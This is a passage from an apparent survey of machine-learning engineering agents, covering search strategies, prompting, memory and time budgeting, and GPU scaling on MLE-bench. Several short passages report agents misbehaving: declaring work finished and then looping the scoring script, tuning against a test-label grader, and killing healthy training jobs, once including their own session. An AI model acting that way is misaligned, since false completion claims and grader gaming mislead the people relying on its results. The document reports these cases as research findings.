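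MLEvolve's count of zero returns to abandoned approaches probably overstates its contrast with skilled people. When a tree search goes back to an old script and extends it, it creates a new branch. The researchers read each branch as a separate history, so their count would not include such returns. MLEvolve's histories also had a median of five versions, which gave it few chances to abandon an approach and come back to it. The result for Codex is more informative because Codex keeps no branches.

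### Ensembles that do not grow

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, often as a weighted average. It helps most when its members make different mistakes. Suppose that two models have unbiased errors with the same variance σ², and that the correlation between their errors is ρ. The error of their simple average then has variance

σ²(1 + ρ)/2

If the errors are identical, ρ is 1 and averaging doesn't reduce the variance. If ρ is 0.5, the variance falls by a quarter. When all the members of an ensemble make similar errors, adding a different kind of model can therefore help much more than reweighting the existing ones.

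*TraceML* found that 78% of Codex's ensemble edits re-weighted the existing models without adding any. MLEvolve mostly averaged copies of the same model trained with different random seeds, while top-ranked people's most common ensemble edit was to add a new member.

In the human histories, the next version was 6.4 percentage points more likely to improve after someone added or changed an ensemble member, and 5.8 points less likely after someone only adjusted the weights. These are associations, and people may turn to re-weighting when they have run out of better ideas, which would make it look worse than it is. For Codex, neither kind of edit changed the chance of improvement.

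The task prompt may have encouraged Codex's tuning by giving the agents unlimited use of a tool that graded submissions against the test labels, which ordinary MLE-bench runs do not allow. Small changes to a submission are easy to grade, so an agent with this tool has a reason to keep making them.

### A prompt based on human practice

The Carnegie Mellon team then tested whether instructions could change these habits. In a planning prompt of about 1,000 tokens, it told Codex to start with a small working baseline, use cross-validation from the first version, build an ensemble within the first quarter of the run and keep adding models to it. A checklist reappeared every 30 minutes. The underlying model, tools and twelve-hour limit stayed the same.

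The prompt changed some of Codex's habits a great deal. Codex re-weighted ensembles about a fifth as often as before, and it went from making almost no small early edits to making them more often than top-ranked people. It also stopped validating on a single held-out set, which the prompt banned, although top-ranked people did so in about a quarter of their versions. Asking for practices that Codex already followed, such as averaging predictions across cross-validation folds, had no effect.

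Even with the planning prompt, Codex switched between kinds of work less often than people did. People changed their main kind of work, for example from preparing data to training, on 13% to 14% of steps. Codex did so on 7.1% of steps in its earlier runs and on only 2.2% with the planning prompt, even though the prompt told it to cycle between validation, features, models and ensembles.

The table gives the best test score from each run. Where a cell has two numbers, the team ran that condition twice. In the last column, Codex received reminders on the same schedule but without the planning advice.

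| Contest | Measure | No planning prompt | Planning prompt | Reminders only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty | error, lower is better | 0.510 | 0.505 / 0.517 | 0.512 |
| Transplant survival | concordance, higher is better | 0.675 | 0.670 / 0.680 | 0.670 |
| Question-and-answer quality | rank correlation, higher is better | 0.371 | 0.429 | 0.388 |
| Essay grading | agreement, higher is better | 0.771 | 0.817 / 0.808 | 0.796 |
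| Harmful brain activity | divergence, lower is better | 1.050 | 0.718 | 1.377 |
| Catheter position on X-rays | AUC, higher is better | 0.545 | 0.877 | 0.583 |
| Credit-card default | contest's own measure, higher is better | 0.023 | 0.781 | 0.022 |

Scores improved on five contests and stayed within the estimated noise of about 0.01 on the other two. The two largest gains came from baselines that had learned almost nothing. One had an AUC of 0.5, the same as random guessing, and the other scored 0.023 on the credit-card contest, which is also close to chance. In those cases the prompt may mainly have prevented a broken run, which is useful but only weak evidence that Codex made better choices.

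The researchers conclude that the planning advice produced the gains and that reminders alone did not help, but their scores support the first claim better than the second. With reminders only, Codex beat its baseline by 0.017 on question-and-answer quality, 0.025 on essays and 0.038 on X-rays, and each gain exceeded the estimated noise. The full prompt scored higher than reminders alone on all three tasks. However, most conditions were run only once. Every score is also the best that Codex reached with free access to the test grader, so the scores can't be compared with standard MLE-bench results.

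### Memory, search rules and prompts

*TraceML* proposes giving scaffolds a searchable record of a run's earlier versions and a controller that decides when to change direction. Toledo and colleagues had tested simpler forms of both ideas in July 2025 on MLE-bench Lite, using DeepSeek R1, one H200 GPU and 24 hours per run.

They first removed AIDE's memory, its running summary of earlier attempts, and the medal rate stayed almost identical. A summary contains much less than the code of an abandoned version, so a full record might still help, but the result shows that telling the model what it has already tried is not enough.

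They then replaced AIDE's greedy rule with Monte Carlo tree search, which sets aside some effort for branches it has explored little. Starting from the root of the tree, this method repeatedly moves to the version v with the highest value of

U(v) = Q(v) + c √(ln N(u) / N(v))

Here Q(v) is the average validation score in the branch that begins at v, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. N(v) is the number of visits to that branch, N(u) is the number of visits to its parent, and c sets the weight given to exploration. Suppose a parent has ten visits, eight to branch A, where Q is 0.80, and two to branch B, where Q is 0.70. With c = 0, the search picks A. With c = 0.25, the formula gives 0.93 for A and 0.97 for B, so the search picks B.

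With AIDE's prompts, medal rates differed only marginally whether c was 0, 0.25 or 0.75. An evolutionary search, which keeps a population of scripts and sometimes merges two of them, did no better. This may be because a search rule chooses only which script to start from, and the backbone model writes the change. If the model tends to propose the same few changes whichever script it is given, the choice of script matters little.

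Changing the prompts had a clearer effect. Toledo and colleagues kept the greedy rule and made three changes:

- The scaffold asked for simple ideas first and more complex ones later.
- When proposing a draft or an improvement, the model saw only other attempts made from the same starting point. When debugging, it saw all earlier attempts to fix that script.
- The prompts encouraged longer reasoning before each answer, and the model's output roughly doubled.

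The medal rate rose from 39.8% to 45.5%, and tree search with the same new prompts reached about 47%. The team introduced the three changes together, so their separate contributions are unknown.

Under the new prompts, the model still had to propose ideas without exploratory data analysis, relying on a short overview of the data. AIRA2 let the model inspect data and run small experiments before it submitted a candidate. With Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview and eight H200 GPUs, this change raised the mean percentile rank by 5.5 points after three hours but by only 2.3 after 72 hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that fixed prompts mainly slow the search, since the agent can eventually learn much of the same information from repeated full attempts.

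AIRA2's results also cast doubt on the earlier finding about search rules, because noise in the validation scores could hide the advantage of a better rule. With AIRA2's hidden labels and fixed validation data, evolutionary search reached a mean percentile of 71.8 after 24 hours, compared with 64.0 for eight agents that started every attempt from scratch. After 72 hours, the figures were 76.0 and 65.2.

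This comparison shows that building on earlier work helps, but not whether a sophisticated rule is better than a simple one. AIDE's greedy search also builds on earlier scripts, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues did not test a greedy rule under the new scoring. Inheriting code from a good candidate seems to matter more than reading a summary of past attempts, although the two results come from different models and scaffolds.

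### Variety among the first ideas

If a backbone model tends to repeat itself, its first few drafts may restrict everything the agent tries later. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) examined this in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, using about 11,000 agent runs. The runs covered all 75 MLE-bench tasks, six backbone models and two kinds of search, and used 264,000 GPU-hours.

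For each run, the researchers recorded which type of model the agent planned to train in its first five drafts or fewer. They measured the variety across tasks with Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of drafts that use type i. An agent that always plans the same type has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its drafts evenly among four types has an entropy of 2. The agents in the study ranged from roughly 2.5 to 4.5, equivalent to about 6 and 23 equally common types.

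The scaffold affected how varied the agents' first drafts were. With OpenAI's o3 model on the Lite tasks, 70% of AIDE's first drafts used either decision trees or convolutional networks, a standard design for images. With the improved prompts from the AIRA-dojo experiments, the four most common model types together made up 68%.

Agents with more varied drafts won more medals, with a correlation of 0.57. Much of this could reflect the strength of the backbone models, because the results form two clusters. The three models with higher medal rates averaged 3.5 different types in their first five drafts, and the three weaker ones averaged 2.8. *FML-bench* (2025), a benchmark of research tasks, reports that among agents using the same language model, those with more varied exploration also tended to do better. This is some evidence that model strength does not fully explain the link, though it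 too is a correlation.

Audran-Reiss and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with DeepSeek R1 on the Lite tasks, with ten runs per task. The standard prompts asked for varied ideas of increasing complexity. In the low-variety version, the team removed those instructions and told the agent to propose ideas similar to its earlier ones. The agent then used at most two types of model in its first five drafts on 70% of tasks, up from 40% with the standard prompts. The medal rate fell from 45.5% to 38.6% with greedy search and from 47.0% to 38.6% with tree search.

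The low-variety agents had a medal rate close to the 39.8% that AIDE achieved with the same backbone model and tasks. This suggests that encouraging variety produced much of the improved prompts' gain, though AIDE was never told to repeat itself. The experiment also removed the request for increasing complexity, which may matter for reasons other than variety. It only reduced variety, so it can't show that adding more to the standard prompts would raise the medal rate.

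Zhang and colleagues found on MLRC-Bench that more ideas do not always help, and the timing of ideas may matter too. *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) describes a system in which one model writes code and can request ideas from a second model. The coding model rarely requested ideas during its first dozen steps, while it was building a baseline, and did so much more often once it had a submission. The system did better on MLE-bench than agents without the second model. Training the second model on the results of executed code gave a further 11.5% relative improvement in performance.

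In the controlled experiment, much of the benefit of variety came from avoiding ideas that the agent could not implement. When variety was reduced, the share of runs with a valid submission fell from 98% to 92% with greedy search and from 98% to 90% with tree search. Two contests on converting written text into its spoken form accounted for most of this drop and about half of the fall in medals. The low-variety agents repeatedly tried to train the same language model, T5, and ran out of time. The standard agents sometimes made the same mistake, but they had usually tried something else as well.

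## Why do training runs run out of memory or time?

An agent could calculate whether a training script fits on a machine before running it, mostly by multiplication. Language models do this arithmetic easily, yet the agents that kept choosing T5 for the text-conversion contests repeatedly ran out of time. Agents usually fail because they lack a number the calculation needs or never do the calculation.

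### Where the memory goes

A GPU has its own memory, separate from the machine's main memory, and during training it holds four kinds of data. The first is the weights, which are the network's parameters. The second is the gradients, which take up as much space as the weights because there is one for each parameter. The third is the data stored by the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates to the weights. Adam, a very common optimiser, stores two running averages per parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. The fourth is the activations, the outputs of each layer for the examples in the current batch, which the program keeps to compute the gradients.

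In 32-bit precision every number takes 4 bytes. A network with 400 million parameters therefore needs 6.4 GB before it has processed a single example:

| Held in GPU memory | Bytes per parameter | 400 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4 | 1.6 GB |
| Gradients | 4 | 1.6 GB |
| Adam's two averages | 8 | 3.2 GB |
| Total before activations | 16 | 6.4 GB |

Activations grow with the batch size. If P is the number of parameters, b the number of examples in a batch and a the activation memory per example, the total is

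M = 16P + ab

Suppose each example needs 1 GB of activations. A batch of 8 then takes 6.4 + 8 = 14.4 GB, which fits on a 16 GB card such as the P100 that Kaggle offers for free. A batch of 16 takes 22.4 GB, which is too much for that card but just fits on the 24 GB A10 in MLE-bench's standard machine, so the same script can run on one card and crash on the other. Actual memory use is somewhat higher than these figures because the software also needs working space.

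Larger images and longer texts raise the value of a. Prediction needs far less memory than training because it uses no gradients or optimiser averages, so a network that can make predictions on a card may still be too large to train on it.

Main memory can run out as well. A set of 100,000 colour images of 512 by 512 pixels takes 79 GB when each value is an 8-bit integer, and 315 GB after conversion to 32-bit numbers. That fits in the 440 GB of MLE-bench's standard machine, but a preprocessing step that makes a second 32-bit copy would bring the total to 629 GB.

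### Where the time goes

Training time multiplies in the same way. Suppose a script uses five-fold cross-validation and trains for three epochs (passes through the training data) on each fold. If an epoch takes 40 minutes, the script needs 5 × 3 × 40 = 600 minutes, or 10 hours. AIRA2 stops any single execution after nine hours, so it would stop this script before it finished.

After nine hours, the script has trained four folds and half of the fifth. If it writes its predictions only at the end, it leaves no submission file and no score. The agent has then used more than a third of a 24-hour run and received only a timeout message, although four usable networks were in memory just before the script stopped.

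### Why agents that can do the sums still fail

To estimate whether a training run will fit in memory and finish in time, an agent needs to know the activation memory per example and the minutes per epoch. No task description contains these figures. Both depend on the combination of hardware, network and data, so the agent has to measure them.

*MLE-World* shows how hard it is to predict whether a training script will run out of time. It gave language models the code, the installed packages, an overview of the data and the time limit, but not the hardware, and asked them to predict what the script would do. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at maximum reasoning effort, recognised 21% of the scripts that would time out, and Qwen3-Coder-Next recognised 25%. A much smaller model, which the researchers had trained on logs of earlier runs, recognised 62%. These figures are rough because only 81 scripts in the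 test timed out, but the gap is large. The logs probably taught the small model how fast typical scripts run on those machines, which the larger models had no way to work out.

An agent that does test its script may still miss a memory error, because a trial on the first hundred rows of a dataset can pass when the longest rows come later. *Plumbline* (2026), a paper on finding faults in the training of large language models, traces one out-of-memory error to long rows. The job ran on eight machines, and the failing processes had each requested a single block of hundreds of gigabytes, more than twice the memory they had free. The log did not identify the operation responsible. Its memory use grew faster than the length of the row, and the largest request matched the longest row in the data, which had 4,914 tokens.

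Some scripts fail late because their memory use builds up. Suppose the 400-million-parameter script keeps each fold's network, gradients and optimiser averages on the 16 GB card after training. The first fold runs normally at 14.4 GB. The second starts with 12.8 GB already occupied and crashes after two hours. An agent that reads "out of memory" will probably halve the batch to 4, but the second fold still needs 16.8 GB and crashes again. With a batch of 2, the second fold fits at 14.8 GB, but the third crashes. If the epochs still take 40 minutes, the agent has lost eight hours to three attempts. It kept reducing the batch in response to the error message, when the script needed one more line to clear the old network after each fold.

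Such build-ups are common outside agents' code too. *Understanding LLM-Centric Challenges for Deep Learning Frameworks* (2025) counts 2,656 reports about memory and resource efficiency, 10.3% of the bug-related issues it examined. These include leaks and fragmentation that grow over long runs. Agents can also cause build-ups by the way they run a script. In *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), some agents declared their work complete and then ran the scoring script in a loop to use up the remaining time. Each call opened a new GPU session and recompiled code, and memory filled faster than it was released. Raising the memory limit helped but did not solve the problem.

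Some resource failures produce no error message. When a GPU runs out of memory, the training library normally raises an error that the agent can read, but when main memory runs out, the operating system may kill the process before Python can print anything. The log then stops, perhaps with the word "Killed". A scaffold that kills a slow script can leave a very similar log. The agent then has to guess whether the script needed less data, a smaller network or fewer epochs, and a wrong guess wastes another run.

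### Observations from 2024 and counts from 2026

The earliest evidence on how agents handle resources comes from the original MLE-bench experiments of 2024. Chan and colleagues reported that all three scaffolds they tried failed to account for computing power and time limits. Some attempts ended early because the agents overloaded the disk or memory, even though the machine had 440 GB of memory and about 4 TB of disk. In a separate experiment, the team varied the hardware for GPT-4o in the AIDE scaffold. The agent won medals in 8.7% of runs with the standard GPU, 9.1% with no GPU and 10.2% with two GPUs, differences that are within the margin of error. The team read several logs from the two-GPU runs and found no attempt to use the second GPU.

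MLE-bench does not count resource failures, but it reports how often runs produced no submission file for any reason. With AIDE, this happened in 29% of runs using GPT-4o and under 2% using o1-preview. Resource failures can therefore have left very few o1-preview runs without a submission, though they may have stopped many individual scripts within those runs.

These models are now two years out of date. The largest recent count, in *MLE-World* (October 2026), covers 497,056 scripts that AIDE wrote for 17 of the 22 Lite tasks, using five Qwen models of 4 to 122 billion parameters. Of these, 40.7% ran cleanly, 52.3% crashed, and 7.0% timed out or were interrupted. Most crashes came from ordinary programming errors, such as a value of the wrong type or a misspelled name.

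The crash count has no separate category for running out of memory. These errors would normally fall under Python's general "RuntimeError" or the remaining "other" group, which together make up 19% of crashes. At most about 10% of all the scripts could therefore have crashed for lack of GPU memory, and the true figure is probably much lower, because both groups contain many other errors. However, the team had removed runs that hit the limit on main memory and 11,549 runs cut off by the agent's overall deadline, so the published rates leave out some of the resource failures that an agent would meet in practice.

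On four image tasks that the team left out of the count, including the retina contest, only 2.3% to 11.6% of executions finished cleanly with a submission, compared with 38.6% on the 17 tasks it kept. The paper does not break these failures down by cause, so many of them may be crashes from faulty code.

All four of those tasks belong to MLE-bench's low-complexity group. The complexity labels leave out training time, so a task can be easy to program but need a long training run. Still, harder tasks tend to have more data. In a 2025 conference presentation, Chan and colleagues reported that the datasets total 158 GB for the 22 Lite tasks and 3.3 TB for all 75, an average of about 7 GB per Lite task and 59 GB for each of the others. Resource failures should therefore be more common on medium- and high-complexity tasks, but none of these studies has measured the rate at each level.

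Other studies group failures in ways that hide the cause. *Operand Quant* (2025), a paper on a single-agent system, lists eleven MLE-bench tasks that failed because of "data or environment issues". In one of them, the agent must supply the missing word in each of a large number of sentences. AIRA2 later reached the top of that contest's leaderboard with eight H200 GPUs, so the task was possible. In *MLZero*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2025) sort failures by the stage at which they occurred, such as preprocessing or implementing the algorithm, and have no category for memory or time. They also warn that a system that fails early never reaches the later stages, where a more ambitious script might fail in other ways. A low rate of resource failures can therefore mean either that an agent plans well or that its scripts crash before training starts.

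The choice of tasks can hide failures too. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested only on contests whose collected winning notebooks ran for 25.5 minutes or less on average. This reduced the computing time the experiment needed, but excluded the contests where a time limit is most likely to matter.

The clearest recent comparison of how often agents time out is *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which analyses results on Terminal-Bench, a set of general computer tasks that agents do through a command line. The weakest agents, including those using Qwen 3.5 9B and GPT 5.4 mini, ran out of time more often than they submitted wrong answers. The analysis leaves out about 27% of the original trials because faults in the testing infrastructure spoiled them. Resource failures are hard to count partly because a fault in the agent's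 code and a fault in the machine can look the same.

People run into these limits too. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) covers failures reported by users of open-source language models. Memory problems were the second most common cause of crashes, with 79 cases, 54 of which involved GPU memory.

### Trying out the expensive part first

The quickest remedy is a dry run, a short trial before the full training job. Suppose that one batch of the 10-hour script takes 0.8 seconds and an epoch contains 3,000 batches. A trial of 50 batches takes 40 seconds, and its speed implies 40 minutes per epoch and 10 hours in total. The agent then knows within a minute that it has to drop a fold, which cuts the total to 8 hours, or train for two epochs instead of three, which cuts it to 6 hours and 40 minutes. The first few batches are often slow while the program starts up, so the estimate should leave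 them out.

A dry run for memory should use the full batch size and the largest examples, and it must include at least one complete update. Adam usually creates its averages at the first update, so a trial that only computes predictions misses both the averages and the gradients, which together take 4.8 GB in the example above. *Plumbline* ran a check on long rows and reproduced the eight-machine error on one machine in about three minutes. A short trial can't detect memory that builds up over hours. Running two folds of a cross-validation script on very little data and comparing the memory in use at the start of each would reveal the fault in the earlier example.

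*MLE-World* replaces some runs with a small model's predictions. Its search never executes a script that the model predicts will time out, because a timeout takes more time than any other failure. However, the model misses more than a third of the timeouts, and the paper does not measure how much this rule contributed to the agent's results.

### Spending less memory, at a price in time

If the batch doesn't fit, the script can process it in parts. This is gradient accumulation. To imitate a batch of 16, the script computes the gradient g₁ for 8 examples, then g₂ for another 8, and updates the weights only once, using

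g = (g₁ + g₂)/2

When the error is an average over examples, this equals the gradient for all 16, but memory stays at 14.4 GB instead of 22.4 GB. The match is not exact for networks that adjust their activations using each batch's statistics, because those statistics now come from 8 examples instead of 16. Simply halving the batch would double the number of updates and make each one noisier, so the learning rate may need adjusting.

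Gradient accumulation does not help when even one example is too large to fit in memory. A script can then use gradient checkpointing, which discards most activations and recomputes them during the backward pass. This adds roughly one forward pass to each training step. Since the backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, training takes about a third longer, and the 10-hour script now takes more than 13 hours. An agent that fixes a memory failure this way without redoing the time estimate may run out of time instead.

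*MLE-World* used both techniques to train its own model of about 4 billion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, a full copy on each GPU would take up 64 GB of an H200's 141 GB. Each of the eight GPUs processed one sequence of up to 12,288 tokens at a time and accumulated gradients over 16 sequences, for an effective batch of 8 × 16 = 128 sequences. Training took 43 hours, far longer than the time limits in most agent experiments.

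### Saving partial results

A checkpoint in the more usual sense is a copy of the network that the script saves to disk during training. If the 10-hour script saves one after every epoch, it loses half an epoch of training when it hits the nine-hour limit. A second run can load the last checkpoint and finish the remaining two epochs in 80 minutes. The script could also write a submission file after each fold and improve it as more folds finish.

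In *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026), a run that exceeds its time limit can still earn a result if it has saved a network that the grader can rebuild. Agents have 40 to 120 minutes per task on one A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory, and their scripts must save checkpoints along with their scores. When time runs out, the benchmark program stops the agent and grades the best saved checkpoint it can find.

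*Benchmarks as Software* reports that 11.8% of timed-out trials on Terminal-Bench passed. The benchmark also grades whatever an agent has left behind when time runs out; without that rule, every timed-out trial would have counted as a failure. The figure comes from general computer tasks and will be different for model training.

A checkpoint used to resume training has to include the weights and Adam's two averages, which together take 4.8 GB for a model with 400 million parameters. If the script never deletes old checkpoints, fifteen of them take 72 GB, and an agent that runs such a script for dozens of candidates may fill the disk.

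Raising the limits does not work well when the agent is repeating a mistake. *AgenticDataBench* (2026), a test of agents that analyse data, found the largest share of time-related failures on marketing tasks, mainly because agents kept reloading files of about 1 GB. Raising the overall limits mostly prolonged unproductive loops, and allowing more time per step sometimes made the agents' reasoning worse.

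### Debugging while the session is open

In AIDE, fixing each crash takes a separate debug step. AIRA2 lets the model work in an open session, where it can run a few lines, read the error, check memory use and try again before it submits a candidate. Each worker runs in its own container, so the kind of crash that ended entire attempts in 2024 does not stop the search or the other workers.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared this design with a version that gets only one turn per step. Both used Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview and eight H200 GPUs on MLE-bench-30, with three runs per task:

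| Time | Mean percentile, interactive | Mean percentile, single-turn | Difference in points | Medal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 59.9 | 54.4 | 5.5 | 38.9% and 33.3% |
| 24 hours | 71.8 | 68.6 | 3.2 | 57.8% and 52.2% |
| 72 hours | 76.0 | 73.7 | 2.3 | 61.1% and 60.0% |

The advantage shrinks because the single-turn version can make the same repairs, though each one uses a full attempt. The differences are also small compared with the standard errors of about 3.5 points on each mean.

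Crash repair accounts for only part of this gain. The interactive agents could also explore the data, run small experiments and decide how much to attempt in one step, and the experiment did not measure the effect of each ability separately. The experiment also provides little evidence about memory failures. Each worker had a GPU with 141 GB of memory, almost six times as much as MLE-bench's A10, so scripts probably ran out of memory less often than they would on ordinary hardware. Interactive debugging might help more on a GPU with less memory, but nobody has tested this with AIRA2.

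Agents that can stop running jobs can also waste a run by stopping it by mistake. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) describes four cases in which an agent stopped a healthy training job because it mistook CPU time for elapsed time. CPU time adds up the work of all processor cores, so a job that keeps 20 cores busy accumulates 20 minutes of CPU time every minute. The agents concluded that their scripts had been running 13 to 42 times longer than they had. In 2 of 27 trials, Claude Code tried to stop a script with a command that also matched its own process, which ended its session mid-task.

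## How well do agents use the time and hardware they have?

The agents that mistook CPU time for elapsed time stopped healthy jobs, but other agents have done so even with the correct figures. *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 20 research tasks on language models. The agents ran on models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 and had servers with eight 80 GB GPUs. In one case, a training run needed about 10 hours and the agent had about 21 hours left, enough to finish the run and spend about 11 hours on a second attempt. Instead, the agent wrote that progress was very slow and its time limited, killed the run and looked for something that would train faster.

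Wu and colleagues blame this on short-sightedness and a mis-specified objective. In another case, an agent generated large amounts of text with a slow general-purpose library when a much faster one was available. Here they argue instead that a time limit gives the agent no direct feedback to learn from, so it has no reason to become more efficient. That might also explain the abandoned training run, but they tested neither explanation.

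Newer models also leave time unused. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two long runs with Claude Opus 4.8 in which the agents could check their remaining time, computing power and model budget throughout. Both runs used less than half of their model budget. One agent declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. In one run the agent ruled out six approaches in the first 14 hours, then never revised its approach although 110 hours remained. The paper suggests that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour. An agent can reread and edit a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon, but it seems to plan as if it worked at a person's pace.

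Agents also wait for jobs that have stopped making progress. Garikaparthi and colleagues describe a Claude Code agent whose training log stopped growing at 12:57. Between 20:46 and 22:13, the agent checked the log at least six times and found the same timestamp and file size each time. It noticed that the timestamp hadn't changed, but decided the program was probably buffering its output and kept waiting. Agents in this study tended to check whether a process existed and whether the GPU was busy, and a program stuck in an endless loop passes both checks.

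The team also gave its GPT-5 agent a tool for running several jobs at once. On the robot problem, the agent started three jobs, took their empty logs as a sign of failure and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. With the tool, the agent's average score across the five problems was 13% of the published results, compared with 39% without it, though the lower figure comes from single runs. Other agents launched compute-heavy jobs before checking that the code was correct, or left no time for the final grading.

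### Why each wrong idea is expensive

Most agents wait for one training run to finish before they choose the next. Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that such an agent tests about 1 to 20 candidate solutions a day on tasks that require heavy training.

Suppose that each run takes three hours and one proposal in five improves on the best score so far. In 24 hours the agent can test eight candidates and expect 1.6 improvements, with a 0.8⁸, or 17%, chance that none of them helps. If each run took 20 minutes, the agent could test 72 candidates and expect about 14 improvements. The figure of 14 is optimistic because improvements become harder to find as the score rises, but testing a hallucinated optimisation direction still uses a much larger share of the 24 hours when runs are slow.

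The number of attempts also depends on how long the agent lets each one run. Kampa and colleagues gave agents 40 to 120 minutes per task on one A100. Depending on the task, agents using Claude Opus 4.7 started an average of 4 to 16 training scripts, and agents using Kimi K2.6 started an average of 7 to 24.

### One full run or several short trials

An agent can buy more attempts by shortening them. Suppose it has eight ideas for the retina model and each needs three hours of training, so that testing them all would take 24 hours. It could proceed in stages instead:

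1. Train all eight for 15 minutes, which takes 2 hours.
2. Continue the best four until each has had one hour, which takes 3 more hours.
3. Continue the best two until each has had three hours, which takes 4 more hours.

The total is 9 hours, which leaves 15 for new ideas. The scripts must save checkpoints so that training can continue where it stopped.

The saving doesn't help if the first stage eliminates the best idea. A small network might score 0.88 after 15 minutes and 0.90 after three hours, while a larger one scores 0.84 and then 0.92. If four other candidates beat 0.84 in the first stage, the agent discards the larger network, which would have won. AIRA2 nearly made this mistake with the Mulliken charges on the molecular task. Short trials are safer for comparing networks of similar size, and before dropping a candidate with a low score, an agent should check whether the score is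 still rising.

Stopping early carries no such risk when a partial result already settles the question. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova et al., 2026) includes research tasks with this property. In one, an agent must decide which of nine optimisers to adopt for training a language model. An optimiser qualifies only if its training takes at most 25% longer than the baseline's and its loss at step 1,000 is at least 0.005 lower. Eight of the nine fail one of these conditions within the first half hour of their first run, and further training cannot change that.

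With careful scheduling, it takes 4.0 hours to answer the question on four GPUs. Claude Opus 5.5 ran every optimiser to the end of training, 50 runs in all, and took 19.0 hours. Its answer was correct, and its GPUs were busy 93% of the time. The language model cost about $2 and the GPU time about $520.

### Busy GPUs and useful ones

Pakhomov and colleagues ran nine such tasks on simulated GPUs, which replay recorded training runs to the agent's code at their original speed. This made it affordable to test eight models, including the Claude 5.5 family and GPT-6 Astra. Without help, the agents spent 52% of their GPU time on work the answer required and 22% on unnecessary work, and they left the GPUs idle for the other 26%. The team kept only tasks on which waste had persisted in earlier trials, so these percentages don't show how much time agents waste in general.

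Much of the idle time came from starting a long job too late. In three of the tasks, agents needed every result, and one evaluation took 8.1 hours, far longer than the rest. Agents started it more than an hour into the run in 32 of 38 cases, and the median start was 3.4 hours in. The other GPUs then ran out of work before it finished.

Simple instructions did not solve the problem. When Pakhomov and colleagues told Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 to keep every GPU busy until all runs had finished, GPUs were almost never idle while a job was ready to start. But unneeded work rose from 21% to 26% of GPU time, because the agents launched more of the available jobs. A job scheduler had a similar effect. Pakhomov and colleagues also cite the experiments behind Malena, in which reminders about low hardware use reduced MLE-bench scores.

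Agents can keep hardware occupied when the system around them supports it. *Athanor* (2026) reports on a 104-hour campaign to improve trained language models in which GPUs sat idle waiting for an agent for less than 1% of GPU-hours. The GPUs' own readings showed them computing for about 75% of the available time. The campaign cost about $11,800, including 9% for the agents' own language-model use. The GPU readings can't show how many of the experiments were necessary, since the Opus agent above also kept its GPUs busy. People waste training time too. A 2019 study of a company's GPU cluster, cited by Pakhomov and colleagues, found that successful jobs used an average of 62% of their GPU time after their training loss had come within 0.1% of its lowest value.

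### What more computing power buys

Early agents gained little from extra resources. In 2024, Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o, running in the AIDE scaffold, 100 hours per task instead of 24, and its medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%. A second GPU made no clear difference.

AIRA2 uses extra GPUs by design. A worker starts a new candidate as soon as it finishes the last one, so eight GPUs test about eight times as many candidates as one. Hambardzumyan and colleagues measured the effect on MLE-bench-30 with Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview and H200 GPUs. The table gives the mean percentile rank over three runs per task, with standard errors of 3.4 to 3.9 points:

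| Set-up | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 GPUs | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8 GPUs, no shared results | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

After 24 hours, using four GPUs instead of one added 14.4 points, while using eight instead of four added only 0.6, which is well within the noise. Eight GPUs also did slightly better than one for the same total GPU-hours. At 24 GPU-hours, eight GPUs had reached 59.9 in three hours, and a single GPU had reached 56.8 in 24. The gap grew to 7.5 points at 144 GPU-hours.

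The workers in the last row started every attempt from scratch, yet after 24 hours they were 7 points ahead of the single GPU, which could build on its own earlier candidates. By 72 hours the difference had shrunk to 1.7 points, so the seven additional GPUs mostly helped the agent reach the same result sooner. All of these figures depend on AIRA2's hidden scoring, without which the agent stopped improving after 24 hours.

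The team fitted a formula to the results for one, two, four and eight workers:

P = 100 × g/(g + 1), where g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)

P is the predicted percentile rank, t is the time in hours and N is the number of workers. Because of the logarithms, each additional hour or worker adds less than the one before. The formula multiplies the two because progress requires both time and workers. The first part converts g to a scale that approaches 100 but never reaches it. With base-10 logarithms, the formula gives 57, 70 and 74 for one, four and eight workers after 24 hours, close to the measured 56.8, 71.2 and 71.8.

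It also suggests how to divide a fixed budget of C GPU-hours. For a given budget, g is largest when 2.631t equals 4.854N, and since t = C/N, the best number of workers is

N = √(2.631C/4.854)

rounded to a whole number. For 24 GPU-hours this gives four workers for six hours each. Doubling the budget calls for about 1.4 times as many workers, each running about 1.4 times as long. The exact split matters little, though. The formula predicts a percentile of 61 for four workers over six hours, 60 for eight workers over three hours and 57 for one worker over 24 hours.

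The best split also depends on the backbone model. To predict results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Hambardzumyan and colleagues kept the number 4.854, which they think reflects how the workers cooperate, and refitted the other two using runs with one and two workers. The refitted formula predicted the eight-worker results with a typical error of 3.6 points. The number multiplying t fell from 2.631 to 0.481, and the best split of 192 GPU-hours changed from ten workers for 19 hours to four workers for 48 hours. A laboratory that changed models without refitting the formula could divide its GPU-hours badly.

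### Choosing experiments by cost as well as score

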